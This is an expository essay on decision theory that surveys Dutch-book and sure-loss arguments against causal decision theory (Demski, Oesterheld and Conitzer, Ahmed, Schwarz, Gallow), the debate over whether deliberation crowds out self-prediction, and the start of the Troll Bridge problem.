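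Demski also had a weaker result for actions with probability zero. Suppose an agent is certain that it will two-box and gives one-boxing a counterfactual value of 0, while a method like Taylor's limits gives one-boxing a conditional value of 10. The bookmaker pays the agent 0.1 to accept a contract that pays U − 5 if it one-boxes. The agent accepts because it is sure the contract will never apply. While choosing, it can pay 0.2 to cancel the contract. It then values one-boxing with the contract at −5 and one-boxing after cancelling at −0.2. It would therefore rather lose 0.1 on the two trades than one-box and keep a contract with a conditional expected payoff of 5.

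Demski called this "moderately damning", but the agent doesn't one-box in either way. It two-boxes and keeps the 0.1, so the bookmaker loses money. The agent's preference between the two ways of one-boxing follows from its belief that the large box is empty. That belief is what is in dispute, so the preference gives a causal decision theorist no new reason to abandon it.

### Predicting a choice while making it

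Some philosophers think that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that no one can assign a probability to an action while deciding whether to take it. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes a weak and a strong version. The weak thesis is that someone who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of zero or one. This would help Demski, because it rules out the certainty that defeats his bookmaker. The strong thesis is that she gives her options no probabilities at all. If the strong thesis is true, neither P(a) nor the price P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)| exists.

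Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis with an argument about bets. Suppose action A is worth 8 to you and action B is worth 10, and someone offers you a bet that you will do A. If winning would net you 3, you should take the bet and do A, since you will end up with 11, whether you pay 1 for a ticket that returns 4 or 97 for a ticket that returns 100. But you should refuse to pay 1 for a ticket that returns 2, because doing A would then give you only 9. Your willingness to bet depends on the net gain rather than the odds, so no betting odds express your probability of doing A.

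Rabinowicz notes that this reasoning assumes you are certain you will do whatever has the highest expected utility. Given that assumption and small bets, the argument shows only that you are sure you will do B. It shows less about someone who has not yet worked out which action is better.

Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different argument, which concludes that you have no probabilities for your options while you deliberate. Suppose that you strictly prefer a to b and can combine either with a bet that pays S if you do a. Doing a and taking the bet is your best option at any price below S, so your fair price for the bet is S. If betting odds measure your beliefs, you are certain that you will do a. Levi holds that something is an option only if you regard it as a serious possibility, so b is no longer an option. Since the same reasoning applies to every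 choice, a rule for choosing would never have anything to rule out if you had these probabilities.

Levi's conclusion rests on the assumption that probabilities for actions have to match fair betting odds. He allows that a deliberator could have probabilities of some other kind, but thinks they would be useless to her. His version of the weak thesis doesn't help Demski much either, because it requires every option to be a serious possibility, and Levi thinks a serious possibility can have probability zero.

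Rabinowicz objected that an agent's willingness to take a bet together with an action does not show that she would take the bet alone, since she may not want to risk her money if she doubts that she will perform the action. Levi answered that in his example the bet and the action form a single option under her control. He agrees that she can have probabilities for what she will do if she can accept or refuse the bet but does not control whether the action happens, because she is then predicting her action.

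This distinction matches the bookmaker's two offers. He sells the contract before the choice, when the agent can treat its action as something to predict, and he offers to buy it back as part of the choice. Levi does not object to probabilities for future choices, so he could accept the first offer. The second offer does not directly require a probability for the action, because the agent only has to compare keeping and selling the contract under each action.

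The strong thesis also creates a problem for causal decision theory. With a perfect predictor, the probability that the large box is full equals the probability of one-boxing. If an agent has no probability for one-boxing, she has none for a full box, so the physical value of one-boxing, 10p, is undefined and the bookmaker has no cdt(a) to write into his contract. The agent can still see that two-boxing brings 1 more whether the box is full or empty. In Death in Damascus, however, which city is better depends on where Death is, so a causal decision theorist who accepts the strong thesis avoids the Dutch book only by losing the expectations she needs to compare the cities.

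EDT is less vulnerable. Rabinowicz argues that it needs only probabilities for outcomes given actions, and that an agent might have these without having probabilities for the actions themselves. He adds that evidence can restore the missing probabilities. For example, suppose you think a predictor has a 0.9 chance of being right whichever option you take, and that you have a 0.9 chance of doing what it predicted, whatever that was. The only probability of one-boxing consistent with both beliefs is 0.5.

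On the other side, James Joyce has argued that any plausible account of agency requires people to have beliefs about their own actions while they deliberate, even though those beliefs do not help to justify the actions. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) replies to arguments for the thesis that appeal to agency, betting, and Levi's worry that rules of choice would become empty. According to Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction*, Hájek concludes that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and that only bad arguments support it.

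Liu and Price defend the thesis against Hájek by connecting it to the "transparency" of first-person thought. When someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather rather than your mind. Similarly, when you ask yourself what you will do, you may end up thinking about what to do. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, denies that "What will I do?" and "What should I do?" are equivalent throughout deliberation. Someone who starts thinking about whether to gamble can know that she usually gives in, which is evidence that she will gamble but not a reason to. The two questions become equivalent only at the end of deliberation, and only if she believes that she is rational.

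Schwarz's description fits Demski's argument, in which the agent buys the contract before deciding what to do. The strong thesis is a serious objection only if the agent has already lost its probabilities when it buys the contract, and Levi's argument does not show that it has.

### Bets that change the situation

Spohn's example also raises a problem for the second premise, because a bet on one's own action can change the action. This was the difficulty with the cosmic-ray case, which Alex Appel raised under the name Diffractor. In that case, the agent almost never goes right unless a ray has damaged its circuits. If a bet is generous enough to make the agent deliberately go right, then going right no longer provides the evidence of damage that the bookmaker wanted to exploit.

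Demski's first repair charged the agent only if it went right. Before the choice, the agent could agree to pay 0.01 if it went right, in return for 0.02 if it went right and a ray hit. While choosing, it could give up its claim to the 0.02 in return for 0.001 if it went right. An agent that accepted both offers and went right would lose 0.009, but one that went left would lose nothing. Demski saw that this was not a Dutch book and replaced it with the ticket that pays 2 if a ray hits and the agent goes right.

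That answers Appel's objection, but the loss of 0.9 millionths is certain only if the agent also sells the ticket when a ray hits. Suppose that the chance of a ray is one in a million, that a ray always sends the agent right, and that the agent otherwise goes left:

| What happens | Result if the sale always goes through | Result if a ray also prevents the sale |
|---|---|---|
| No ray | −0.9 millionths | −0.9 millionths |
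| Ray | −0.9 millionths | almost +2 |
| Average | −0.9 millionths | +1.1 millionths |

If the ray disrupts the whole choice, including the sale, the agent makes a profit on average, just as Mennen's exploring agent did. The bookmaker could arrange the sale separately, before a ray can interfere. But the sale would then no longer be part of the action, so the agent would value the ticket by its ordinary beliefs at two millionths and refuse to sell it for a tenth of a millionth. The Dutch book works only if the sale is part of the agent's choice and still goes through when a ray overrides that choice, and Demski's example does not explain how that would happen.

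Another commenter asked whether buying the contract might change the agent's later choice. If so, the price should depend on P(a | the agent buys the contract) rather than P(a). The new probabilities might also change the agent's counterfactual expectations enough that it no longer wants to sell. The commenter concluded that the argument limits how far the two expectations can differ but doesn't show that they must be equal.

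Demski replied that the bookmaker can make the stakes as small as he likes, for example by multiplying every payment by 0.001. A small bet should not affect a choice unless two actions are exactly tied. The commenter answered that decisions do not always change smoothly with utilities, but thought this might not matter much.

The objection matters most in Demski's best example, Death in Damascus, because the two options are exactly tied. Suppose that the man gives each city probability ½ and buys a contract that pays 0.5 − U if he goes to Aleppo. If he still gives each city probability ½ when he chooses, the contract is worth nothing to him and he sells it for 0.1. But if buying it somehow raised his probability of going to Aleppo to 0.7, the counterfactual value of going there would be 0.3, and the contract would be worth 0.2. He would then rather go to Aleppo with the contract than sell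 it for 0.1. That preference is unlikely to last, because Damascus would now be worth 0.7, against 0.5 for Aleppo with the contract, and he would lean back towards Damascus. The Dutch book therefore still works if he returns to ½ before he chooses.

Demski also defended the premise by comparing it with ordinary practice. People do not usually ask whether accepting a bet against a claim will make the claim more likely, and most Dutch books assume that it will not. They also allow bets on events that the bettor can influence, such as an election in which the bettor votes. He considered an imp that sits on your shoulder and predicts your actions without affecting them, and asked why ordinary Dutch books should apply to the imp's beliefs about you but not to your own. The commenter pointed out that the imp never has to choose, so the bookmaker cannot make it the second offer. Demski agreed and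 said he had meant the imp only as an aid to intuition.

He admitted that different laws of probability might apply to actions one can influence, though he did not know what they would be. In his view, someone who accepts Dutch-book arguments in general has to explain why no situation could include these particular bets. That seems fair for Death in Damascus, where nothing prevents a bookmaker from offering the bets. It is a weaker defence in the cosmic-ray case, where it is hard to describe a sale that meets the argument's conditions.

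### Decisions, beliefs and the two prices

The third premise can look like a trick, because a bookmaker can exploit any agent that gives the same contract different values at two different times, and this seems to be no reason to blame the agent's counterfactuals. One commenter objected that causal decision theory is a rule for making decisions, not for forming beliefs. An agent that follows it uses the calculated values only to rank its options, and never believes that one-boxing would have the outcome its calculation gives. On this view, buying the contract is the first of two decisions, and the agent should use its counterfactuals for both.

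Suppose the agent does use them for both. In the version of Newcomb's problem with p = 0.5, the contract pays U − 5 if the agent one-boxes. To evaluate buying it, a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if she bought it. Buying it does not affect the predictor, the boxes or her later choice, so they keep their ordinary probabilities. With probability 0.5, she will one-box and find the large box full, and the contract will pay 5. Otherwise, she will two-box and it will pay nothing. So the counterfactual value of buying the contract is 2.5, the same as its ordinary expected value.

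While choosing, she holds the contents of the large box fixed, so the contract looks worthless and she sells it. The same rule produces both prices. At the first decision, she is predicting her later action, so she takes into account its correlation with the box's contents. At the second, she is choosing that action and, under her rule, ignores the correlation. The objection is correct that causal decision theory does not change anyone's beliefs, but the Dutch book depends only on how she ranks her options.

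This answer relies on what physical counterfactuals imply about the purchase. Demski's target is wider, since CDT in the broad sense allows any counterfactuals, but he admitted he was assuming "reasonable" ones. Without that assumption, an agent might believe that buying the contract would cause a disaster, and so refuse it.

Permissive CDT has trouble ruling out the belief that buying the contract would cause a disaster. Its axiom requires counterfactuals to match the facts only when their condition is true. If an agent is certain it will refuse the contract, the axiom does not limit what the agent can believe would happen if it bought. Nor can the bookmaker exploit that belief with a second contract on the purchase, because the agent assigns the purchase probability zero. Demski can reply that nobody has a good reason to believe a small bet causes disasters. This is plausible, but it is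 a further requirement on counterfactual beliefs, which the Dutch book assumes without proof.

### What a sure loss proves

Losing to a bookmaker who wins by knowing more than the agent does not show that the agent is irrational. A bookmaker who knew all of mathematics, for example, could take money from anyone who did not. But Demski's bookmaker needs only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a) to write and price the contract, and the agent knows all three. He does not need to know what the agent will do, because he profits whichever action it takes.

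A critic might argue that the agent has a good reason to change its price, because considering an action involves supposing that it takes that action, and this supposition is new information. Demski answered that considering an action is different from learning that one will take it, and that the agent observes nothing between the two offers. He added that new information would not justify the trades anyway. A rational agent may sell a bet at a loss after bad news, but it should not buy a bet that it knows it will want to sell at a loss whatever the news is.

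In the picnic example, the agent values the contract at 5 after a dry forecast and at 0 after a wet one, and these average to today's value of 2.5. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent values the contract at 2.5 before the choice and at 0 under either action. Zeros cannot average to 2.5, so learning cannot explain the change.

A foreseeable change in price may not always show incoherence. Suppose you know that you will get drunk tonight and sell your coat for almost nothing. You might sensibly pay a friend to stop you, and you would then be certain to lose some money without having made a mistake this morning. Mahtani rejects the Dutch book for Reflection and leaves open whether one works for the rule that people should update by conditional probability. A causal decision theorist can't defend herself with the coat example, however, because she approves of both her prices, whereas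 you think that your drunken judgement will be bad. Before she buys the contract, she thinks that she will be right to treat it as worthless while choosing.

Bets made at different times also let an agent refuse the first one. In 1992, Patrick Maher objected that a rational person would foresee such a Dutch book and decline to bet. Skyrms (2016), in *A mistake in dynamic coherence arguments?*, replied that the classical arguments contain no formal mistake, but accepted that the objection suggests a stricter test, in which the agent must lose even when it plans ahead. Demski's first version passes this test because the bookmaker makes his second offer whether or not the agent took the first bet. In the revised version, the bookmaker offers only to buy back a contract that the agent has already bought. An agent that plans ahead could then escape by refusing the contract, unless the bookmaker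 makes a second offer either way, as in the first version.

Another reply is that both CDT and EDT agents sometimes want to bind their future selves, so inconsistency over time is not unique to CDT. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski acknowledged that both theories have this problem and was unsure how much it matters that only CDT allows this Dutch book. He later argued that EDT is consistent in a large class of problems.

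Picture everything the agent might do and observe as a branching tree, and let h be a point where it will choose between a and b. Suppose that the payoff depends only on what happens and on the actions the agent actually takes, and not on what it would have done at points it never reaches. At the start, the expected utility of taking a at h is

P(h) · E(U | h, a) + P(not h) · E(U | not h)

Replacing a with b at h changes only E(U | h, a), not the chance of reaching h or what happens on other branches. So if the agent prefers a to b when it reaches h, it also preferred a at the start and has no reason to bind itself to another action. The argument does not cover problems where the payoff depends on the agent's policy, because what the agent would do at h can then affect other branches or the chance of reaching h.

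The argument covers Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent values one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 1, both before the prediction and when it chooses. A causal decision theorist who could commit to one-boxing before the prediction would pay almost 9 to do so, since she would get 10 instead of 1. Once the boxes are in front of her, she would rather take both.

A causal decision theorist can describe her preferences consistently. If someone offered beforehand to change only her later choice and leave the prediction as it was, she would decline for the same reason she later two-boxes. Schwarz similarly proves that if a plan has the highest causal expected utility given that the agent follows it, the rest of the plan still does once the agent has carried out the first part. This result covers plans the agent has settled on, whereas Demski's bookmaker makes his first offer while the agent is still undecided.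 Demski also thought the more useful test was whether an agent would want to bind itself, and a causal decision theorist would.

Demski's tree argument relies only on consistency over time, which is a different standard from average winnings, so it does not show that EDT makes people richer. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a decision problem with a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than causal decision theory, and argues that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average.

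Some causal decision theorists accept sure losses of other kinds. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post that defends causal decision theory, describes a game in which each player decides whether to open a box and can first buy a side bet for $65. When a causal decision theorist plays with an exact copy of herself, both buy the bet, both open the box, and each loses $5 however a coin lands. She could have gained $35 on tails if the other player had left the box shut, so her loss depends on what the other player does. Demski's bookmaker needs only one agent and wins whatever else happens, which makes his case harder to dismiss.

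The last reply is that the losses may be too small to matter. Logical induction requires that no trader can win an unlimited amount while risking only a finite one. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the same kind of problem, with a constant gap of 9 between the two expectations for some action. In each round, the bookmaker can win at most 9 times the action's probability in that round.

His possible winnings grow without limit if that probability is 1/n, reaching about 67 after a thousand rounds, but never exceed about 15 if it is 1/n². Demski suspected, but did not prove, that something like this difference determines whether the agent must close the gap. The agent would have to close it if the action's probabilities sum to infinity, even if each one becomes very small, but could keep it if the sum is finite.

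Logical induction allows small losses because a limited reasoner cannot find every inconsistency at once. This reasonably excuses an agent that has not yet noticed that its two expectations differ, but it is a weak defense for a causal decision theorist, who knows about the gap and believes more thought would not remove it. If the action is rare enough, she can still say that the bookmaker will never win much from her.

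## Parallel arguments in academic philosophy and the causal theorist's replies

Demski's bookmaker earns nothing from an agent that is certain what it will do. For this reason, Newcomb's problem is a poor way to exploit a causal decision theorist. She also won't overpay to enter it, because she expects the large box to be empty. Several academic philosophers have therefore built problems in which causal reasoning itself leads her to hand over money. The simplest comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 paper in the *Philosophical Quarterly*.

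### Two boxes that lose money on average

A seller offers a buyer two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his average winnings and has no random device that she can't predict.

Whichever box he buys contains $3 with probability 0.25, so on average it is worth $0.75 and he loses $0.25. An EDT agent buys nothing.

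A causal decision theorist holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first box or the second, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Each box is full unless she predicted he would buy it:

P(first box full) = p₀ + p₂

P(second box full) = p₀ + p₁

Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀. At least one of them must therefore be ½ or more, and the buyer values that box at ½ · 3 − 1 = $0.50 or more after paying for it. This holds whatever probabilities he assigns to the predictions, so even if he revises them, he will still consider at least one box worth buying.

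| p₀ | p₁ | p₂ | Causal value of buying the first box | Causal value of buying the second box | Average result of buying either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 1.10 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.40 | −0.25 |

A defender might ask which theory's method this average uses, because the two theories calculate expectations differently. But once the buyer has bought his box, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and worth less than he paid. He could have predicted this regret beforehand.

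### Paying to avoid the offer

The seller could turn the average loss into a sure one by letting the buyer return his box for a small fee. But a buyer who foresaw this might not buy, so Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra choice before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she gives the buyer the option of paying $0.20 to cancel that offer.

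On Monday, the buyer treats his Tuesday choice as something to predict, like any other future event. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 is better, so he pays, even though he could have refused on both days and lost nothing.

Planning ahead protects an agent who foresees the resale of Demski's revised contract, but this buyer pays because he plans ahead. He also can't complain that the seller knows more than he does, since a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes without letting the seller look inside.

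The sure loss adds less to the case against causal decision theory than it first seems to. An EDT agent who knew that she would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, just as someone might pay a friend to stop her from selling something while drunk. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this and say the mistake is Tuesday's purchase. If a causal decision theorist can show that buying a box is rational, or that her theory doesn't recommend it, the Monday payment raises no further objection to her theory.

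### Where Ahmed and Korzukhin locate the fault

In his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed had earlier built a sure loss out of two small bets. Schwarz calls the case Psycho Insurance. Pressing a button pays you $1 if a predictor expected you not to press it and costs you $1 if the predictor expected you to. After choosing, but before seeing the result, you may bet that the prediction was right. You win $0.50 if it was and lose $1.50 if it wasn't.

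| What you do | Predicted to press | Predicted not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −1 | 1 |
| Don't press, then bet | −1.50 | 0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | 0 | 0 |

You trust the predictor, so you know that you will take the bet. Suppose you initially think there is a 70% chance that the predictor expected you to press. If you hold the prediction fixed, leaving the button alone and then betting is worth −$0.90, while pressing and then betting costs $0.50. So you press, bet, and lose $0.50 whatever the predictor expected.

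Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, attributes such losses to a shift in what the agent counts as relevant. While she is choosing, causal decision theory requires her to ignore what her action indicates about things it doesn't cause. Once she has chosen, that evidence matters to her next decision. Ahmed blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own actions, from which they may disregard connections any observer can see. The buyer of the boxes fits this description well, because on Monday he agrees with an outside observer about what Tuesday's box will be worth.

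Theodore Korzukhin offers another diagnosis, based on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, her confidence that the coin landed heads should be ½, and "thirders" say it should be ⅓. Christopher Hitchcock had published a Dutch book against causal decision theorists who are halfers. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin 2020) added one against those who are thirders, using a generalised version of the puzzle. Together, the two arguments leave a causal decision theorist open to a sure loss on either answer.

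According to Korzukhin, the cause is that causal decision theory lets the values of "epistemically impossible outcomes", which the agent's own beliefs rule out, influence a choice. In Death in Damascus with a perfect predictor, for example, the man is certain that he will not go to Aleppo and find Death elsewhere, yet his reason for going there is the value of that outcome. Christiano's simple argument is a similar objection to ranking actions by prospects the agent never expects to face.

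The diagnosis doesn't cover the two boxes, though, because a buyer who thinks the prediction is right 75% of the time considers it quite possible that his box is full. His mistake, if he makes one, is to give that possibility too much weight. The Sleeping Beauty cases also don't favor EDT as clearly as they seem to, since Conitzer had published a Dutch book in 2015 against Beauties who follow EDT. An agent that loses its memory between bets is easy to exploit, so these cases are weaker evidence against any particular decision rule than cases without amnesia.

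### Deliberating until the choice is stable

Brian Skyrms, James Joyce and others reply that a causal decision theorist shouldn't act on the beliefs she happens to start with. If she notices herself leaning towards an action, that is free evidence about what the predictor foresaw, and she should use it. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, sets out the procedure as a loop:

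1. Calculate the causal expected utility of each option from your current beliefs.
2. Become more confident that you will take the option that looks best.
3. Revise your beliefs about the state of the world to fit.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

In Death in Damascus, the loop ends at the even split between the two cities.

The procedure does not protect the buyer from losing money. Suppose he starts out 60% confident that he will buy the first box and 40% confident that he will buy the second, and that when the seller is wrong, she always predicts the other box. He then thinks it 55% likely that she predicted the first. That makes the first box worth $0.35 to him and the second $0.65, so he leans towards the second. The procedure stops when he is equally confident of each. Both boxes then look worth $0.50 to him and buying neither is worth 0, so he rejects the only option that avoids a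 loss. If the seller can still foresee which box he will pick from the tie, he loses $0.25 on average.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replied to Oesterheld and Conitzer with a stricter condition, much like ratifiability, that an option must still look best at the moment of choosing it. Buying either box fails this condition, because a buyer who settles on one box becomes confident that it is empty and the other is full. Buying nothing also fails, because the buyer would then expect the seller to have foreseen it and filled both boxes, making each worth at least $1.25 more than its price. The EDT agent, who looks sensible for buying nothing, is therefore turning down two boxes that she thinks are probably full.

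Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can foresee his indecision but not how it will end, the box he takes is full half the time. He then gains $0.50 on average, does better than the EDT agent, and has no reason to pay on Monday. If the seller can also foresee how the indecision will end, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz sees no appeal in buying a box even then, but allows that rationality might not settle what to do.

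That is a reasonable defence of the theory against the charge that it recommends a loss, but it gives the buyer little help. He still has to do something on Tuesday, and a theory that forbids every option can't rank declining above the others.

The reply works better against Psycho Insurance. Setting aside a complication about the later bet, Schwarz finds three stable states in this case. You can decide to press and expect −$0.50, decide not to press and expect $0.50, or remain evenly undecided and expect $0. His preferred form of causal decision theory selects the best of these, so you don't press, whatever you believed at the start. You can't keep the starting belief of 70%, because as you become convinced that you won't press, you also become convinced that the predictor foresaw this.

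A more lenient version that accepts any stable state might still allow the loss, depending on what you would believe if you left the button alone after deciding to press it. If you would then think the prediction was wrong, you would refuse the bet and break even, so pressing would not be stable.

### Repairing the theory

Solomon defends causal decision theory in cases closely related to the two boxes by giving the agent an aversion to risk. In the Frustrater, a problem due to Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. If the predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, the other holds $100. If it expected her to take the envelope, each box holds $50. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected the envelope and 25% likely for each box. A risk-neutral causal decision theorist values either box at $50. Solomon uses Lara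 Buchak's theory of risk, in which an agent starts from the worst outcome and gives reduced weight to the chance of doing better. With squared probabilities as the weights, each box is worth

50 · 0.75² + 50 · 0.25² = 31.25

and she takes the envelope. Spencer also described a two-stage version, in which the agent can accept $35 to avoid facing the Frustrater. A causal decision theorist who expects to take a box accepts it, although $40 was available for certain, but one who expects to take the envelope does not.

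Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that the buyer is risk-neutral, but the repair would achieve little even without this stipulation, because a good enough predictor can still profit from a buyer this cautious. With the same weights, a box that he thinks is 50% likely to be full is worth 3 · 0.5² − 1 = −$0.25, so he declines. Now let the seller be right 90% of the time and a full box contain $5 instead of $3. At least one box must then seem to him worth at least 5 · 0.5² − 1 = $0.25, so he buys, and his average loss rises to $0.50.

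Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more promising change, in which the buyer uses several probability distributions at once. The first box is probably empty under one distribution, and the second is probably empty under another. If he judges each box by the distribution that is worst for it, he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays more under every distribution. However, he no longer has a single expected utility for each action, so Demski's bookmaker has no single cdt(a) to write into a contract.

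The causal theorist can also follow whatever plan she would have committed to at the outset. On Monday, she would prefer the plan to refuse everything to the plan to pay $0.20, so she avoids the sure loss. She still loses on average in the single-choice version, because she has no earlier decision at which to plan. This policy also lets trivial decisions change later choices. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the plan she would have made at her first decision, she one-boxes because the peppermint decision came before the prediction.

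### Doubting the predictor

A causal decision theorist might instead deny that anyone could predict her well enough. *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation by Lu, raises this objection to another of Ahmed's cases, which adds a third option to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a coin that Death can't predict and let it decide where the man goes. The coin gives him an even chance of survival, which under EDT is worth far more than going to a city where Death is almost certainly waiting. Under CDT, the values of the two cities add up to the full value of his life, so one of them is always worth at least half, and he won't pay for the coin. Lu argues that the case needs an explanation of how Death can foresee every human choice but not a coin toss, and that with one, paying for the coin no longer seems obviously right.

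The seller of the two boxes needs no such powers. The buyer will take one of the boxes, so a seller who guesses at random is right half the time, and one who does any better can profit by adjusting the prize. With 55% accuracy, she could set the prize at $2.10. At least one box would then look to the buyer to be worth at least $0.05 more than its price, but the buyer would lose about $0.06 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. One online program had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

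Even if the buyer has a coin, causal decision theory never gives him a positive reason to toss it, because tossing is at best as good as buying the better box. The seller can also watch for a toss and empty both boxes if the buyer lets chance decide. Buying at random would then cause the buyer to lose about $1, so he goes back to choosing predictably.

### Judging choices one at a time

The two-day version and Ahmed's cases also assume that a series of choices can count against the rule that produced it. Ahmed defends this assumption with a case in which the causal decision theorist's own argument for two-boxing seems to count against her. *Evidence, Decision and Causality* describes a Newcomb's problem in which the small box is empty and the large one holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent then bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25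 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

She trusts the predictor, so she bets that it was right. If she has also two-boxed, she ends up with $25, whereas one-boxing and betting that it was wrong would have brought her $75, whatever the prediction was. People take both boxes because doing so is sure to bring more than taking one, and Ahmed argues that whatever supports choosing the option that is sure to bring more in single acts also supports it in sequences of acts.

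*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, another of Schwarz's posts, answers that an agent controls only her present act. Two players who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would both have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, an agent placing her bet can't change how many boxes she took. An EDT agent also does worse here than she could have. If the prediction was one-boxing, she gets $125 by one-boxing and betting on the predictor, but would have got $175 by two-boxing and betting the other way. This troubles her less, since she never accepted the argument from guaranteed improvement.

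Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, takes the defence further and accepts a larger loss. An agent chooses among boxes A, B and C. The predictor, who is right 80% of the time about the box she ends up with, puts $100 in the next box in the cycle and a bill for $100 in the one after that. If she first picks A, an assistant offers to swap it for B at a price of $60, with C no longer available. By causal reasoning, B is worth $70 more than A however likely she thinks she is to swap, so she pays. The same happens with any first choice. On average she breaks even on the boxes and loses the $60 she paid to swap, although she could have picked her final box at the start for nothing.

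Gallow calls this an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". The agent acts rationally at each moment, but she can't bind her later self, and her choices add up to a loss. Schwarz objects that a tragedy of the commons requires conflicting interests, whereas the earlier and later selves both want the largest total. He thinks the predictor treats EDT agents and causal decision theorists differently. When an EDT agent takes box A and keeps it, the predictor has usually left A empty and put $100 in B. When a causal decision theorist takes A and then swaps, the predictor has usually put the $100 in A and left B empty. If Schwarz is right, the causal decision theorist's loss is another case of a predictor offering some agents worse options, as two-boxers say of Newcomb's problem.

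EDT also leads to awkward sequences of choices. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gallow adapts from Ian Wells, an EDT agent plays on behalf of an orphan who can see into the boxes. She expects $90 for him from the first box and $20 from the second. If she lets him tell her what he sees, she will take the second box, because whatever he reports, it holds $10 more than the first. She therefore lets the organisers take $60 from him in return for not hearing his report, since that leaves him an expected $30 rather than $20. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) generalises the point by showing that, under the assumptions behind these charges of inconsistency, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar problem.

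Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that inconsistency over time is not always a fault. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist's preference changes when the prediction ends her influence over the box. But no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction, the buyer learns nothing, and his valuation changes only because he now faces the choice. This answers the defence that circumstances have changed, but a philosopher who judges each act separately can still accept the result. She then has to defend the single purchase on Tuesday without attributing the loss to a sequence of choices.

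### How the targets differ from Demski's

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their single-choice case a "devastating counterexample" to causal decision theory in its usual two-boxing form. That form relies on physical counterfactuals, which hold the boxes fixed while the buyer's action varies. An agent following timeless decision theory would imagine the prediction changing with its output, so it would value each box at −$0.25 and decline to buy. Demski's contract can still be used to exploit that agent in other problems.

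The contract would also work on the buyer. If he is equally likely to buy either box, the two expectations for buying the first are 0.50 and −0.25, so a contract on that purchase is worth 0.5 · 0.75 = $0.375 to him beforehand. He could avoid this by being certain of his choice, but that would not protect him from the seller, because a buyer who was sure of taking the first box would value the second at $1.25 or more.

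The arguments also lead to different remedies. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that a causal decision theorist must either change her theory substantially or give up two-boxing, with EDT as the obvious replacement. Demski requires only that the two expectations agree, which an agent could achieve by revising either one. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, for instance, studies models of deliberation in which introspection breaks the correlation between the agent's choice and the contents of the boxes, so that EDT comes to recommend the same choice as causal decision theory.

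Taken literally, Korzukhin's diagnosis conflicts with Demski's view on one point. It implies that if an agent is certain it will not take an action, the outcomes of that action should not influence its choice, because its beliefs rule them all out. Demski wants the agent to keep a counterfactual value for the action anyway, because otherwise it cannot notice that the action might be the better one.

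## Troll Bridge: why equal values need not mean the same reasoning

Even if counterfactual expectations have to equal conditional ones, Demski does not drop the distinction and calculate the first from the second, because of a decision problem called Troll Bridge. In this problem, an agent that evaluates its actions by conditional expectations avoids a bridge it could safely cross, even though every step of its reasoning is valid.

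The problem began as a counterexample to a conjecture, discussed by Garrabrant, that the lengths of proofs could justify some logical counterfactuals. Eisenstat presented it in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, using a few lines of code to describe an agent and its world. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a second version of the conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. Demski later added the story about a troll in his post *Troll Bridge*, which credits all the results to Eisenstat.

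### The bridge and the proof

An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth +10 and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the purely logical version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, meaning PA proves a contradiction. Almost everyone believes PA is consistent, and if it is, the bridge is safe.

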